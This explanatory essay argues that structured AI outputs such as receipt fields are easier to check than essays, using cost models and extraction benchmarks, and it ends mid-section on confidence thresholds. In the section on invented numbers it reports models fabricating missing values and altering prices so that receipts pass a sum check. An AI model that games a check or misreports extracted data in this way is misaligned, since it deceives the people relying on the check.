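# Why Checkable AI Output, Such as Receipt Fields, Is Easier to Trust Than Open-Ended Prose

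## What it takes to check an AI output

A bookkeeper can photograph a receipt and ask a large language model that accepts images for the date, the merchant and the total. She can then ask the same model for an essay on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. Both answers arrive quickly and look competent, but the receipt fields are much easier to check. She can compare the total the model gives with the one printed on the receipt, whereas there is no such document to compare the essay with. She can look up its traffic figures one at a time, but this may take her longer than writing the essay would have, and she still has to decide whether the argument is any good.

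The *ground truth* is the accepted correct answer used to score an output. The *original* is the document, recording or source that an output is supposed to reproduce or report, in this case the receipt. A *check* is any procedure, by a person or a program, that tests whether an output is correct. The *effort of checking* is the time or money needed to test one output, regardless of what it took to produce. The original and the ground truth usually agree, but if the till misprinted the total, a model that copies it will match the original and still give the wrong amount paid.

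"Trust" combines three separate questions: how often the output is right, whether the user could find out that a particular output is wrong, and whether the user does find out, which depends on someone checking. Suppose a model gets 97 of 100 receipt totals right and 97 of 100 factual claims right. Someone with the receipts might find the three wrong totals in fifteen minutes, while finding the three wrong claims could take a full working day. If the outputs go straight into the accounts or the newsletter, nobody finds the errors in either. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, describes this happening in software, where companies' AI tools write more code than their staff can review and the companies often release it anyway.

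### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to carry out. Solving a sudoku, his simplest example, means trying many candidates against the constraints. Checking a finished grid means confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes holds the digits one to nine, which anyone can do without knowing how to solve the puzzle. John D. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the more extreme case of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but multiplying a proposed pair to check it takes a split second. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is acceptable wherever checking is far easier than producing, which is right as long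 as the user does check.

Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to verify the sum is to add them again. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

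The gap can also change, because someone can do part of the checking in advance. A competition maths problem is trivial to mark with an answer key. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but a good set of test cases can be run on any number of submissions. In both of Wei's examples, someone does the preparation once and every later check is easy. A receipt doesn't even need that preparation, since the customer has the answer key before the model reads anything. With prose, the work of checking tends to be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that in scientific papers, an author structures an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning.

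Wei lists five properties that make a task checkable in the sense he cares about:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

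He wrote the list to explain which tasks AI developers can most easily train models to do, so some of the properties matter less to a person checking a single output. She has little use for a ranking of a thousand candidate totals, for example. The first, second and fourth properties matter a great deal to her, and a legible receipt has all three. Parts of an essay, such as its dates, can have them even if the whole essay doesn't.

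### Why some outputs are hard to check

*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. It says this can happen because nobody has made the goal clear, or because the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has met it. In the second case, the check may be expensive, its result may come late, or few people may be competent to carry it out.

The most obvious difficulty in checking an output is the time it takes. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) describes a million PDF files, each containing a particular table, sometimes as text and sometimes as a blurry image. The model has to return the number in the second row and third column. To verify one answer, a person has to open the file, find the table and read off the number, which means repeating the entire task. This is the same kind of job as reading a receipt, but a copied value is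 easy to check only if the checker can find it quickly in the document. She can do that on a receipt, but in a 300-page filing she needs help, such as a note of the page the model read from.

Delay is another obstacle to checking, and money does less to remove it. Testing the bison diet would take years of people eating bison. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes delay in a model with two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result rises with the wait for feedback and the wages of scarce experts. When the gap between these costs is large enough, verification may be technically possible but not worth paying for.

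The people most inclined to use a model often lack the expertise to check its output. Someone who doesn't know which statistical test suits her data can ask for an analysis, but *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) observes that judging whether the analysis is appropriate takes the same knowledge as choosing it. The paper also claims that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify. That seems too strong. Typed-up receipts are easy to check, and most businesses would be glad to hand off the typing because it is dull and there are many receipts.

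Finally, a task may have no agreed answer. Two careful readers can know everything relevant about a poem and still disagree about whether it is beautiful, so Yang leaves such tasks out of the verification problem. Reviewers could also all agree and still be wrong if human judgement on a task is systematically flawed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) reserves the term "fuzzy" for tasks that have this problem and also lack clear criteria. A larger budget would pay for opening the PDFs or hiring the statistician, but it would not provide a ground truth for the poem.

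### Uncertainty that more information removes

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this last distinction a mathematical form. Take a task with inputs X and target outputs Y. The uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the input is its entropy, H(Y), measured in bits: eight equally likely answers make three bits, two make one. The information that the input supplies about the output is I(X;Y). Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of the task as

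R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty that the input removes. If the input narrows eight equally likely answers down to two, it has supplied two bits out of three and R* is two thirds. No model can exceed the ceiling, however large it is, because processing the input cannot add information that the input never contained.

What is left over splits into two parts:

1 − R* = δr + δu.

The resolvable part, δr, is uncertainty that further information would remove. The subjective part, δu, depends on the reader or on taste, and has no fixed value to look up. In the example with two answers remaining, the missing third is all resolvable if a database can show which answer is correct, and all subjective if the choice depends on which answer a reader likes.

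Majumdar sorts tasks by whether they involve resolvable or subjective uncertainty. Tasks with neither are "fully verifiable", such as arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification. Tasks with only resolvable uncertainty are "ideally verifiable", such as factual questions, where retrieval can help, and medical diagnosis, where more tests can. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable", because some subjective uncertainty remains however much context the model receives. Reading the total from a sharp photograph of a receipt is fully verifiable, like arithmetic. If the photograph is smudged, the total is uncertain until a second photograph supplies the missing information.

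Scoring an output against one reference answer assumes that the task has only one good answer. If there are several, a model can lose marks for choosing a different one, and Majumdar proves that under exact-match scoring the results of two independent runs will then never correlate perfectly. Published benchmark scores provide some evidence for the ceilings. The leading models have bunched near a perfect score on the maths benchmarks where their scores have converged, but well below it on most of the writing benchmarks. That fits the theory, though inconsistent graders could produce the same pattern.

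Majumdar's classes describe whether the input settles the answer, not how much work it takes to check. The sum of two 900-digit numbers is completely determined but still tedious to verify. A low ceiling also doesn't mean an unhappy user, since the bookkeeper needs only one essay and thousands of different ones might serve her perfectly well. Majumdar handles a similar problem in code by treating all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. Part of an essay could be treated the same way, because whether its dates and figures are right is not a matter of taste. A typical essay therefore has many claims that information could settle, though checking them takes work, and an overall merit that information would not settle.

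### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to run an available check depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the loss if someone uses a wrong output, *c* the cost of checking, *d* the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, and *r* the cost of repairing a caught error.

A user who never checks loses *p* × *L* per output on average. One who always checks pays *c* every time, pays for a repair in the share *p* × *d* of cases, and still suffers the full loss in the share *p* × (1 − *d*) where the error slips through. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule: checking pays when

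*c* < *p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*).

In this invented example, the same numbers apply to both jobs. The model is wrong 3% of the time, using a wrong output costs $40, a check catches 90% of errors, and fixing an error costs $0.50. The right-hand side is then 0.03 × 0.9 × $39.50, or about $1.07. Comparing one field (a single named value, such as the date or the total) with a receipt takes about nine seconds, which costs $0.10 at $40 an hour, so the check is worth making. Checking one claim in an essay takes five minutes, which costs $3.33 at the same wage, more than the check is worth.

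| Per 1,000 outputs | Receipt fields | Claims in essays |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking them all | $100 | $3,333 |
| Repairing the 27 errors caught | $13.50 | $13.50 |
| Loss from the 3 errors missed | $120 | $120 |
| Total with checking | $233.50 | $3,467 |
| Total without checking (30 errors) | $1,200 | $1,200 |

A sensible user therefore checks the fields, leaving errors in 0.3% of them, but doesn't check the claims, 3% of which stay wrong. The model was equally accurate at both tasks, so the tenfold difference in remaining errors comes entirely from the cost of checking. If errors are independent, an essay with thirty claims has about a 60% chance of containing at least one false claim, and checking all thirty would cost $100.

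At these prices, the rule makes a field worth checking whenever the error rate exceeds about 0.3%. A claim is worth checking only if the error rate exceeds about 9.4% or, with the rate held at 3%, if a mistake would cost more than about $124. Mistakes would cost that much in plenty of essays, perhaps including a grant application but probably not a school exercise. Assuming equal error rates also favors the essay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests.

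The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming published a version of this rule in 1986 for factories buying parts, as Michel Baudin recounts in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017). Under Deming's rule, a factory should compare the fraction of parts that are defective with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the fraction is higher, it should inspect every part, and if it is lower, it should inspect none. Baudin objects that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. *L* is similarly hard to estimate for an essay. Deming's rule also assumes, according to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, that the factory tests the finished product and that a product with a bad part will fail the test. A bad part that gets past the inspector is therefore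 found before the product reaches the customer. An essay goes through no such test, so a false sentence in it may never be found.

The user also doesn't know *p* in advance. To estimate it, she has to check a sample of outputs thoroughly, so the error rate is easiest to learn where outputs are already easy to check. Sampling is also a poor way to remove errors from a batch. Baudin gives the example of a supplier with three defective parts in its last million, whose next batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% probability of being free of defects. To raise that to 99.9%, the buyer would have to inspect 760 of the 1,000. Similarly, spot-checking a few claims in an essay gives a rough idea of how reliable the rest is but doesn't correct the errors there.

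*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a similar rule for employees who hand tasks to an AI. In this version, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task herself and may fail, so the benefit of catching an error shrinks from *L* − *r* to *w* × *L* − *r* in the notation above, where *w* is her chance of success. Retyping a total from a receipt almost always works and takes almost no effort, while rebuilding a faulty argument may take hours and still fail. In the paper's model, the detection rate also rises with effort, quickly at first and then more slowly, while each further bit of effort is a greater burden on the worker. Under these assumptions, a worker who is bad enough at spotting errors does best by making no effort to look for them.

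The other addition is that the worker and her employer have different losses. For their plots, Huang and colleagues assume that the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. With these values, a worker of middling efficiency comes out 1.1 units ahead if she delegates the task and doesn't check it, because she saves the effort of doing it. Her employer, who cares more about failures and less about her effort, comes out 1.85 units behind. In this model, she skips the check because it would take her effort and mainly benefit her employer, not because she is lazy or overconfident.

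### The objection that checking is not easier in general

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that checking something is not generally easier than producing it, so essays that are hard to check need not be an exception. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. He writes that people often get the intuition that checking is easier from a famous question in computer science, whether P equals NP. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and most computer scientists believe that some of those problems are much harder to solve than to verify. But because NP includes only problems with easy checks, it can't show that checking is easy in general.

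One commenter argued that a customer can avoid difficult checks by asking for output that clearly meets the requirement. If a pile of sand must be more than six inches tall, a pile of 6.0000001 inches is hard to check, but the customer can ask for a taller one, and anyone can make a pile twelve inches tall. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter added that verifying, in the technical sense, means checking a proof that comes with the solution, so a producer who supplies only the program has done only part of the job.

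Wentworth replied that borderline cases are only part of the trouble. Checking gets hard when the checker has to rule out a fault for every possible input, and harder still if somebody is looking for an input that will fool her. He thinks reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Secure software is easier to write than to verify. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) is mostly about exploiting easy checks, but it also acknowledges that showing code has no vulnerabilities can require an exhaustive audit. Wei's own examples include a large website that took engineers years to build and that any layperson can quickly see is working. But a layperson who sees the pages load still can't tell whether an intruder could get in.

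The best answer to Wentworth in that discussion is that a fault is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. The commenter who gave this answer had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly when shown where it was. If so, one AI system could search another's work for faults and a person would only have to confirm them. Wentworth countered that faults too subtle to recognise would also go unnoticed in everyday experience, so not having met any is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter replied that one can look for faults that take an hour to recognise, or ten hours, and that in security the finder can settle the matter by carrying out the attack. That seems a fair reply for software, but it helps less with an essay, where there is often nothing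 to run. Murray also reports a warning from Catalini and his co-authors that when one AI system checks another, the two can reinforce the same errors if they share the same assumptions.

Even on the optimistic view, confirming faults one at a time doesn't establish that none are left, as another participant pointed out. Wentworth's objection therefore holds against the general claim, but not against the narrower claim that checking is easy when the checker compares one definite thing with another, or when she is free to reject any output that comes in a form she can't easily check. The total on a receipt meets the first condition because it is one number in one place. To check whether the model has left out a purchase, the bookkeeper has to read the whole receipt, but a receipt is short. With an essay, she would have to check every sentence to certify that none is false, and she would have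 to know the subject to certify that nothing important is missing. A friend who spots a wrong date in the third paragraph can prove the error to her in a minute, but that doesn't check the other paragraphs.

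## Reading a receipt into fields and checking each one

Extraction means reading a document and returning chosen values from it as a list of fields. The bookkeeper gives the model a photograph of the receipt and the names of the fields she wants, and the model returns a value for each. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), on a model built for reading documents, describes a simple version in which the user sends a list such as "company", "date" and "total". The instructions are to return exactly those names, copy the values as they appear in the image, and leave a field empty if the document has no value for it. For a receipt with several purchases, the user can instead send a template with slots for each item's name, quantity and price and a separate place for the payment totals. The model returns its answer in JSON, a text format that pairs each name with its value so that other software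 can read it.

This form makes some errors easy to see. If she asks for six fields and one comes back empty, she knows what to look for on the receipt. When an essay leaves out an important argument, there is no empty field to show that it's missing. The list of purchases is an exception because nobody tells the model how many rows to return, so a list with a missing row still looks complete.

The last step is the comparison. Researchers who test models use a program to score the output against an answer key that people typed from the receipts beforehand. The bookkeeper has no key, and typing one would be the very work she is using the model to avoid. She has to compare the values with the receipt itself, or let a program test whether they are consistent with each other.

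### What counts as a match

The right way to compare two values depends on the field. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, describe ReceiptBench, a benchmark of 10,656 images of receipts, tickets and hotel bills with 19 fields for each. Their scoring program uses four tests:

| Field | Test | Differences it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tax number | The two strings must be identical | Capital letters, stray spaces |
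| Total | The two amounts must be equal | A zero in place of a blank |
| Seller's name | The strings must have the same meaning | "Co." for "Company", minor typos |
| Line items | Each row must pair up with a row in the key | Order of rows, small differences in wording |

A tax number with one wrong digit belongs to another business or to none, so the program accepts only an exact match. A seller's name can be written in more than one way, so when two versions differ, the program uses a small language model to judge whether they refer to the same business. The model can be wrong, so even a receipt has one field whose check is partly subjective.

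Line items take the most work to check. If the receipt lists coffee, a sandwich and juice, and the model returns the sandwich first, comparing rows by position would mark correct rows as wrong. The program instead scores every possible pair of rows for similarity in spelling, word order and meaning, then finds the set of pairs with the best overall score. It rejects any pair whose amounts differ by more than 0.05. Any unmatched row is either an item the model left out or one it invented. On 400 difficult cases, this method agreed with human annotators 92% of the time.

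Other benchmarks set different tolerances for amounts. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) attaches a test to each field and by default accepts an amount within 0.1% of the answer key. That lets 27.02 pass for 27.00, which hardly matters, but it would also allow a $10,000 error on a $10 million loan. An unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) allows no tolerance on amounts and uses no model as a judge.

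Sometimes a receipt supports two answers. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, ran two models on 3,000 real Swedish receipts, many of them creased, and compared five fields with an answer key. They set aside 488 mismatches because it seemed unfair to call the model wrong. On one receipt, the total was 180 but the card payment was 179.90, so the key had one figure and the model had the other. The bookkeeper can settle such cases once by saying in her instructions that she wants the amount charged to the card.

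### Checking that the numbers add up

Here is an invented receipt with three items, tax and a total. The middle column of readings has one error and the last has two.

| | Printed | One misreading | Two misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 12.50 | 12.50 | 12.20 |
| Second item | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Third item | 4.50 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Tax | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum of these | 27.00 | 27.30 | 27.00 |
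| Total | 27.00 | 27.00 | 27.00 |
| Sum check | Passes | Fails | Passes |

If the model misreads 4.50 as 4.80, the items and tax come to 27.30, which doesn't match the total of 27.00. A program can catch this without anyone looking at the receipt, and it takes very little computing time, even for a million receipts. The check doesn't show which of the five amounts is wrong, so someone still has to compare them with the receipt.

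If the model also misreads 12.50 as 12.20, the second error cancels the first and the receipt passes with two wrong prices. Checking that tax is 8% of the item total doesn't help, because the items still add up to 25.00. Two errors would rarely cancel by chance, since they have to be equal and opposite. The sum also stays the same if the model swaps the prices of two items.

Checking the sums can't catch an error in the date, the seller's name or the tax number. If the receipt says 03/04/2026 and the model returns 4 March when the purchase was on 3 April, every total still agrees, but the expense lands in the wrong month and quarter. Wang and colleagues found models making this swap on ambiguous dates. Looking at the receipt may not settle the date either, because the bookkeeper has to know whether the shop's country puts the day or the month first.

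It is also better if the model doesn't do the adding. In *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues), a system for auditing mortgage applications, the model only writes the formula for an arithmetic rule. An ordinary calculator program computes the result, and a second model checks whether the formula matches the rule. The calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but it can't correct amounts the model extracted incorrectly.

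### How well models read receipts

ReceiptBench appeared in May 2026. Purchases and restaurant bills make up 43.5% of its images, and most of the rest are travel documents such as plane tickets, taxi receipts and hotel bills. Wang and colleagues held back 2,000 images for testing. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of values the model returned that are right) with recall (the share of values in the answer key that the model found). GPT-5 scored 0.7076 overall and 0.4893 on line items. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.7373 and 0.5781.

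These are poor results for a supposedly easy task, but they probably understate how well the models read. Both did better on standardised dates and totals, at 0.87 and 0.91, than on a group of fields that mostly involves copying text from the image, at about 0.73. Copying should be easier, but that group includes some odd fields, such as a list of every clue to the currency, which might contain both a dollar sign and the word "Sydney". Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the benchmark's other images, and it reached 0.7950 overall, which suggests that part of the gap came from not knowing the benchmark's conventions.

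Pelgrom and Grahn's results support the same conclusion. GPT-4o, a model older than GPT-5, made 644 mistakes in 15,000 comparisons, or 4.3%, on the date, total, tax, company name and company registration number. Their count may miss some errors because it leaves out fields that were blank in the answer key, where the model might have invented a value. Still, this error rate is closer to what a bookkeeper with ordinary receipts would see.

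Training a model on one kind of document can hurt its performance on another. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2,998 synthetic bank cheques, and it scored 0.983 on new cheques of the same kind. When they gave it 400 Indian-style cheques, it returned the date 06/05/2024 for every one. All its training cheques were from 2024. The error could be missed on a single cheque but would be obvious once the batch was sorted by date.

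Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, and they score higher on other documents. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 95.4% on a group of dense documents that included receipts, invoices and forms, according to Zhang and colleagues. It worked as a coding agent that could inspect the pages repeatedly and write programs to process them. In November, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on synthetic documents designed to be hard, according to *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Neither score is directly comparable with those from ReceiptBench, but a current model is very unlikely to do as badly on an ordinary receipt as GPT-5's line-item score suggests.

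### Invented numbers and adjusted prices

Two kinds of error in ReceiptBench matter more than the scores because they affect which checks work. The first is inventing a value. When a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini-3-Pro often returned a plausible one, even though its instructions were to leave missing fields empty. Wang and colleagues counted 516 invented values from Gemini, compared with 248 from a small model they had trained. The second is leaving out a value that is on the receipt. The small model did this more often, with 849 such errors.

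For the bookkeeper, a field wrongly left empty is usually better than an invented value, because she can see the gap and fill it. An invented invoice number looks like a real one, and checking the receipt's arithmetic won't expose it because it isn't part of any sum. She has to search the whole receipt to be sure the number isn't there. The same is true of a guessed city. Gemini sometimes returned "London" for a receipt whose only clue to the location was a pound sign.

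A value can also be on the receipt and still be the wrong one. One hotel bill in ReceiptBench shows a balance due of $0.00 because the guest had already paid. An untrained version of the small model returned 0.00 as the total, but the stay had cost $79.33. A check that only confirms that "0.00" appears on the bill would pass this answer, so the check must also confirm that the number is the total for the stay.

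The second telling error concerns line items. Wang and colleagues found that models, Gemini in particular, sometimes changed an item's price or added a tax line that wasn't on the receipt to make the items add up to the total. If the total was missing, models sometimes added up the items and returned the sum as if it were printed on the receipt. The numbers agree here because the model adjusted them, not by coincidence as with the two misreadings in the invented receipt.

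A model that adjusts prices to match the total undermines the sum check. Suppose a model misreads a price on three receipts in a hundred. If the misreadings are independent of everything else, the sum check catches nearly all of them. But if the model adjusts another price on one of the three so that the sum matches the total, the check catches only two. The third receipt passes with two wrong prices instead of one, and nobody looks at the receipts that pass.

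Keeping the rule secret from the model would be difficult. Some developers include it in the prompt to stop the model from confusing the different totals on an invoice. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), for example, tells the model that the gross total equals net plus tax. Even without that instruction, a model that has seen many receipts in training has probably learned that they add up. The sum check compares some of the model's values with others, so the model can affect both sides of the comparison. When the bookkeeper compares a price with the receipt, the model can't change the printed price. A program can run the sum check on every receipt, but only the comparison with the receipt reliably exposes an adjusted price.

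ReceiptBench's answer key also contains mistakes. A commercial service typed the key in ten batches. Wang and colleagues had experts inspect a sample from each and sent back the whole batch if any field was less than 97% accurate. The finished key was 98.7% accurate on average. If that rate holds for the test images, about 500 of their 38,000 values are wrong. That many errors matter little for a model scoring 0.74, but they would make it hard to tell a model that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time. The researchers also screened the key with the sum check, so an annotator who adjusted a price to make a receipt add up would have passed too, though there is no evidence that any did.

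### Longer documents and more fields

Extracting data from a receipt is easy partly because the receipt is short and has few fields. For one of the two benchmarks named ExtractBench, Ferguson and colleagues at the company Contextual AI gave six models 35 documents of five kinds, including loan agreements and company financial reports. The loan agreements averaged 137 pages but had only 13 fields each to extract, and GPT-5 got 86.9% of them right. The financial reports were less than half as long but had 369 fields each, and none of the six models returned a valid answer for any report.

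How much the model has to write seems to matter more here than how much it has to read. Research papers needed only 16 fields, but one was a list of references that could run past a hundred entries, and GPT-5 failed to return a valid answer for any of the papers. Across all the documents, just over half the attempts produced valid JSON. When the researchers tried settings that force a model to follow the requested format, the share fell to 37%, partly because the companies' systems rejected the more complicated templates.

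These models are also no longer current, and most of their failures were obvious. A user who gets an empty response or a broken file knows she has nothing to rely on. The failures in the other ExtractBench are more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages, 27.9% on those over fifty pages, and 1.5% on tables with more than a thousand rows. On long documents, the systems mostly lost marks by leaving out whole rows, not by misreading them.

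A user who compares every returned row with the document could find each one correct and never notice that most of the table is missing. To catch this, she would have to look for each of the document's rows in the output or compare the number of rows. A printed total would also help, provided the model hadn't adjusted the other rows to fit it.

Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service called LlamaExtract. A version of that service came first on their benchmark with 95.6%, and GPT-5.5 came second with 93.6%, at more than three times the cost per page. A two-point lead on a company's own benchmark is weak evidence that its product is better. LlamaIndex also benefits from showing that ordinary models struggle with long documents, but Ferguson and colleagues, who work elsewhere, found that models failed when they had to return long lists.

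Long documents take more effort to check, even per value. Ferguson and colleagues' annotators took about eight hours to produce the answer key for some 1,300 values from a financial report, or 22 seconds per value. They took 17 minutes for 27 values from a loan agreement, or 39 seconds each, probably because they had to find each one in over a hundred pages. Checking an output also involves finding the value, though it isn't the same task as producing a key. The earlier example allowed nine seconds for a receipt field.

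Even finding a value in the document may not be enough to confirm it. One document in ExtractBench Pro is a report of investment holdings followed by several amendments. Page 5 lists one holding as 181,170, but page 32 lists it as 164,865. According to a note on page 2, this kind of amendment replaces the earlier tables. A checker who finds 181,170 on page 5 will confirm the wrong answer unless she has read the note. Checking this value requires interpreting the document, which takes more time and knowledge than comparing two numbers.

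### From correct fields to correct receipts

A high score per field can hide a large number of receipts with something wrong. Suppose a model gets each of ReceiptBench's 19 fields right 98% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that a whole receipt is right is

0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.68.

Out of 1,000 receipts, about 320 would contain at least one error. Raising the accuracy to 99% per field would still leave errors in 17% of receipts, and getting 95% of receipts fully right would take about 99.7% per field. Extracting fewer fields also helps. If the bookkeeper needs only the date, merchant and total, a model that is right on 98% of fields will get all three right on 94% of receipts.

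Errors often aren't independent, because one blurred photograph can spoil several fields. At 98% accuracy, 1,000 receipts with 19 fields each have 380 wrong values. If all of those were on 20 unreadable receipts, the other 980 would be perfect. One misunderstanding can also cause many errors in a long document. In the holdings report, a model that ignores the final amendment gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong. The 68% figure assumes independent errors, so although it is a useful warning about field scores, it is not a forecast for any particular pile of receipts.

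Patel and colleagues measured accuracy on individual fields and on whole cheques, using 750 synthetic cheques with four fields: payee, amount, date and bank. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.928 on the fields, but it got all four right on only 41.7% of cheques. If each field had a 92.8% chance of being right, independent of the others, all four would have been right on 74% of cheques.

The way the researchers calculated F1 probably explains most of the difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they report a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.99 on dates, so wrong dates evidently counted against precision but hardly affected recall. If precision is P and recall is 1, then

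F1 = 2P / (1 + P).

If the same holds for GPT-5, its F1 of 0.772 on dates means only about 63% of the dates it returned were right. Converting its other scores gives 77% for the payee, 94% for the amount and nearly 100% for the bank. Multiplying the four suggests it would get every field right on about 45% of documents, close to the observed 41.7%. Someone choosing a system should therefore ask what share of documents it gets completely right, because an F1 of 0.93 can make a system seem much more accurate than it is.

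On hard documents, the newest models still score well on individual fields but often get something in the document wrong. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 got 93.1% on the field score and 61 of 100 documents completely right, while GPT-6 Astra got 96.3% on the field score but only 59 documents completely right. At least one of the three best systems was perfect on 84 documents, but a user without an answer key wouldn't know which system to believe each time. These documents were all far harder than an ordinary receipt. They averaged 26 pages and more than 1,400 values, and the researchers made them harder whenever the systems they tried did too well. LlamaIndex staff built this benchmark too, although this time their own product came third.

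### When the receipt is forged

All of these checks assume the receipt is genuine. If an employee submits a receipt for a dinner that never happened, a model can copy every field perfectly and the bookkeeper can confirm each one, but the expense is still false. As with a misprinted total, the output matches the receipt, but the receipt is wrong. The sum check doesn't catch this, because a forger can easily make the numbers add up.

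AI has made such forgeries easier to produce. *Expenses fraud* (2025), by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports figures the Financial Times obtained from AppZen, which checks expense claims. AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents AppZen found in September 2025, compared with none in 2024. In *Faking Receipts with AI*, Schneier quotes the newspaper's description of fakes with creased paper, signatures, and items that matched real menus. Most were too convincing for human reviewers to detect, and companies had turned to AI to find them.

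By mid-May 2026, AI-generated receipts made up 70.8% of the fake documents AppZen flagged, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. The headline overstates the finding by presenting it as a share of all expense fraud. The figure covers 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in total. Gaetano (2026) also reports in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* that AI has replaced templates from dubious websites as the most common way to fake a receipt. AppZen can count only the fakes it catches, so the true share could be higher or lower.

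Surveys suggest that using AI to fake receipts is widespread, though the best-known one comes from Emburse, which sells expense software and so has a commercial interest in the result. *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 workers in the US and UK. About 40% of the American respondents said they had used AI to make a fake receipt for a business expense. Some of them were replacing a lost receipt, so the purchase may have been real even though the document was fake.

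AppZen's co-founder says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that forgeries are still an "extremely small percentage" of the receipts employees submit. He also says that employees who forge receipts keep the amounts below the limit under which many companies approve claims automatically. The fakes in AppZen's data averaged about $100. If one receipt in a thousand were a fake of that size, checking for forgery would save at most ten cents per receipt, so a company could reasonably decide not to check. But a dishonest employee who knows the limit can keep submitting claims just below it.

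To detect a forgery, the bookkeeper needs a record that the employee didn't supply. If he paid with a company card, she can look for the same amount and date on the card statement. For a cash purchase she may have to contact the restaurant, which takes much longer than comparing two totals.

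## Choosing which extracted fields a person must look at

Suppose the bookkeeper's employer has a million receipts and needs the date, merchant and total from each. At nine seconds and $0.10 per field, checking all three million fields against the receipts would take 7,500 hours and cost $300,000. If the model is wrong on 3% of fields, 97 of every 100 checks would find no error. She needs a way to find the fields that are likely to be wrong, and she needs to know where on the receipt to look when she checks one.

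### Where on the page to look

The *evidence location* of a value is the page and region of the original document where the model read it. Software usually shows it as a box drawn on the scan, so a reviewer can check the value without having to find it first. This saves a few seconds on a receipt and much more on a loan agreement of over a hundred pages.

Boxes don't make it easier to check for omissions, because a row the model left out has no box, and neither does a field it correctly left empty. A box can also point to a figure that an amendment later in the document replaces.

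For LlamaIndex's ExtractBench, Zhang and colleagues tested in July 2026 how well systems show where in a document they found each value. The page score requires the right value and the right page. The word score also requires the area shared by the system's box and the true box to be at least half of the total area they cover. General-purpose models and coding agents scored zero on both because they don't give locations by default. The best system, LlamaIndex's own, scored 84.9% for pages and 46.4% for words. A competitor's page score fell from 61.7% on short documents to zero on documents of more than fifty pages.

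The word score is stricter than a human reader needs. If the system draws its box around "Total 27.00" and the true box holds only the number, the overlap might be a third, too low to count as a match, but the bookkeeper would see the number immediately. The page score is too lenient for her, since a receipt usually has only one page. The share of locations that would help her is probably between the two scores.

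### Confidence scores and thresholds

A *confidence score* is an estimated probability that a value is correct. A system usually accepts every value that scores at or above a set threshold and sends the rest to a person. The share of values accepted without review is the *coverage*.

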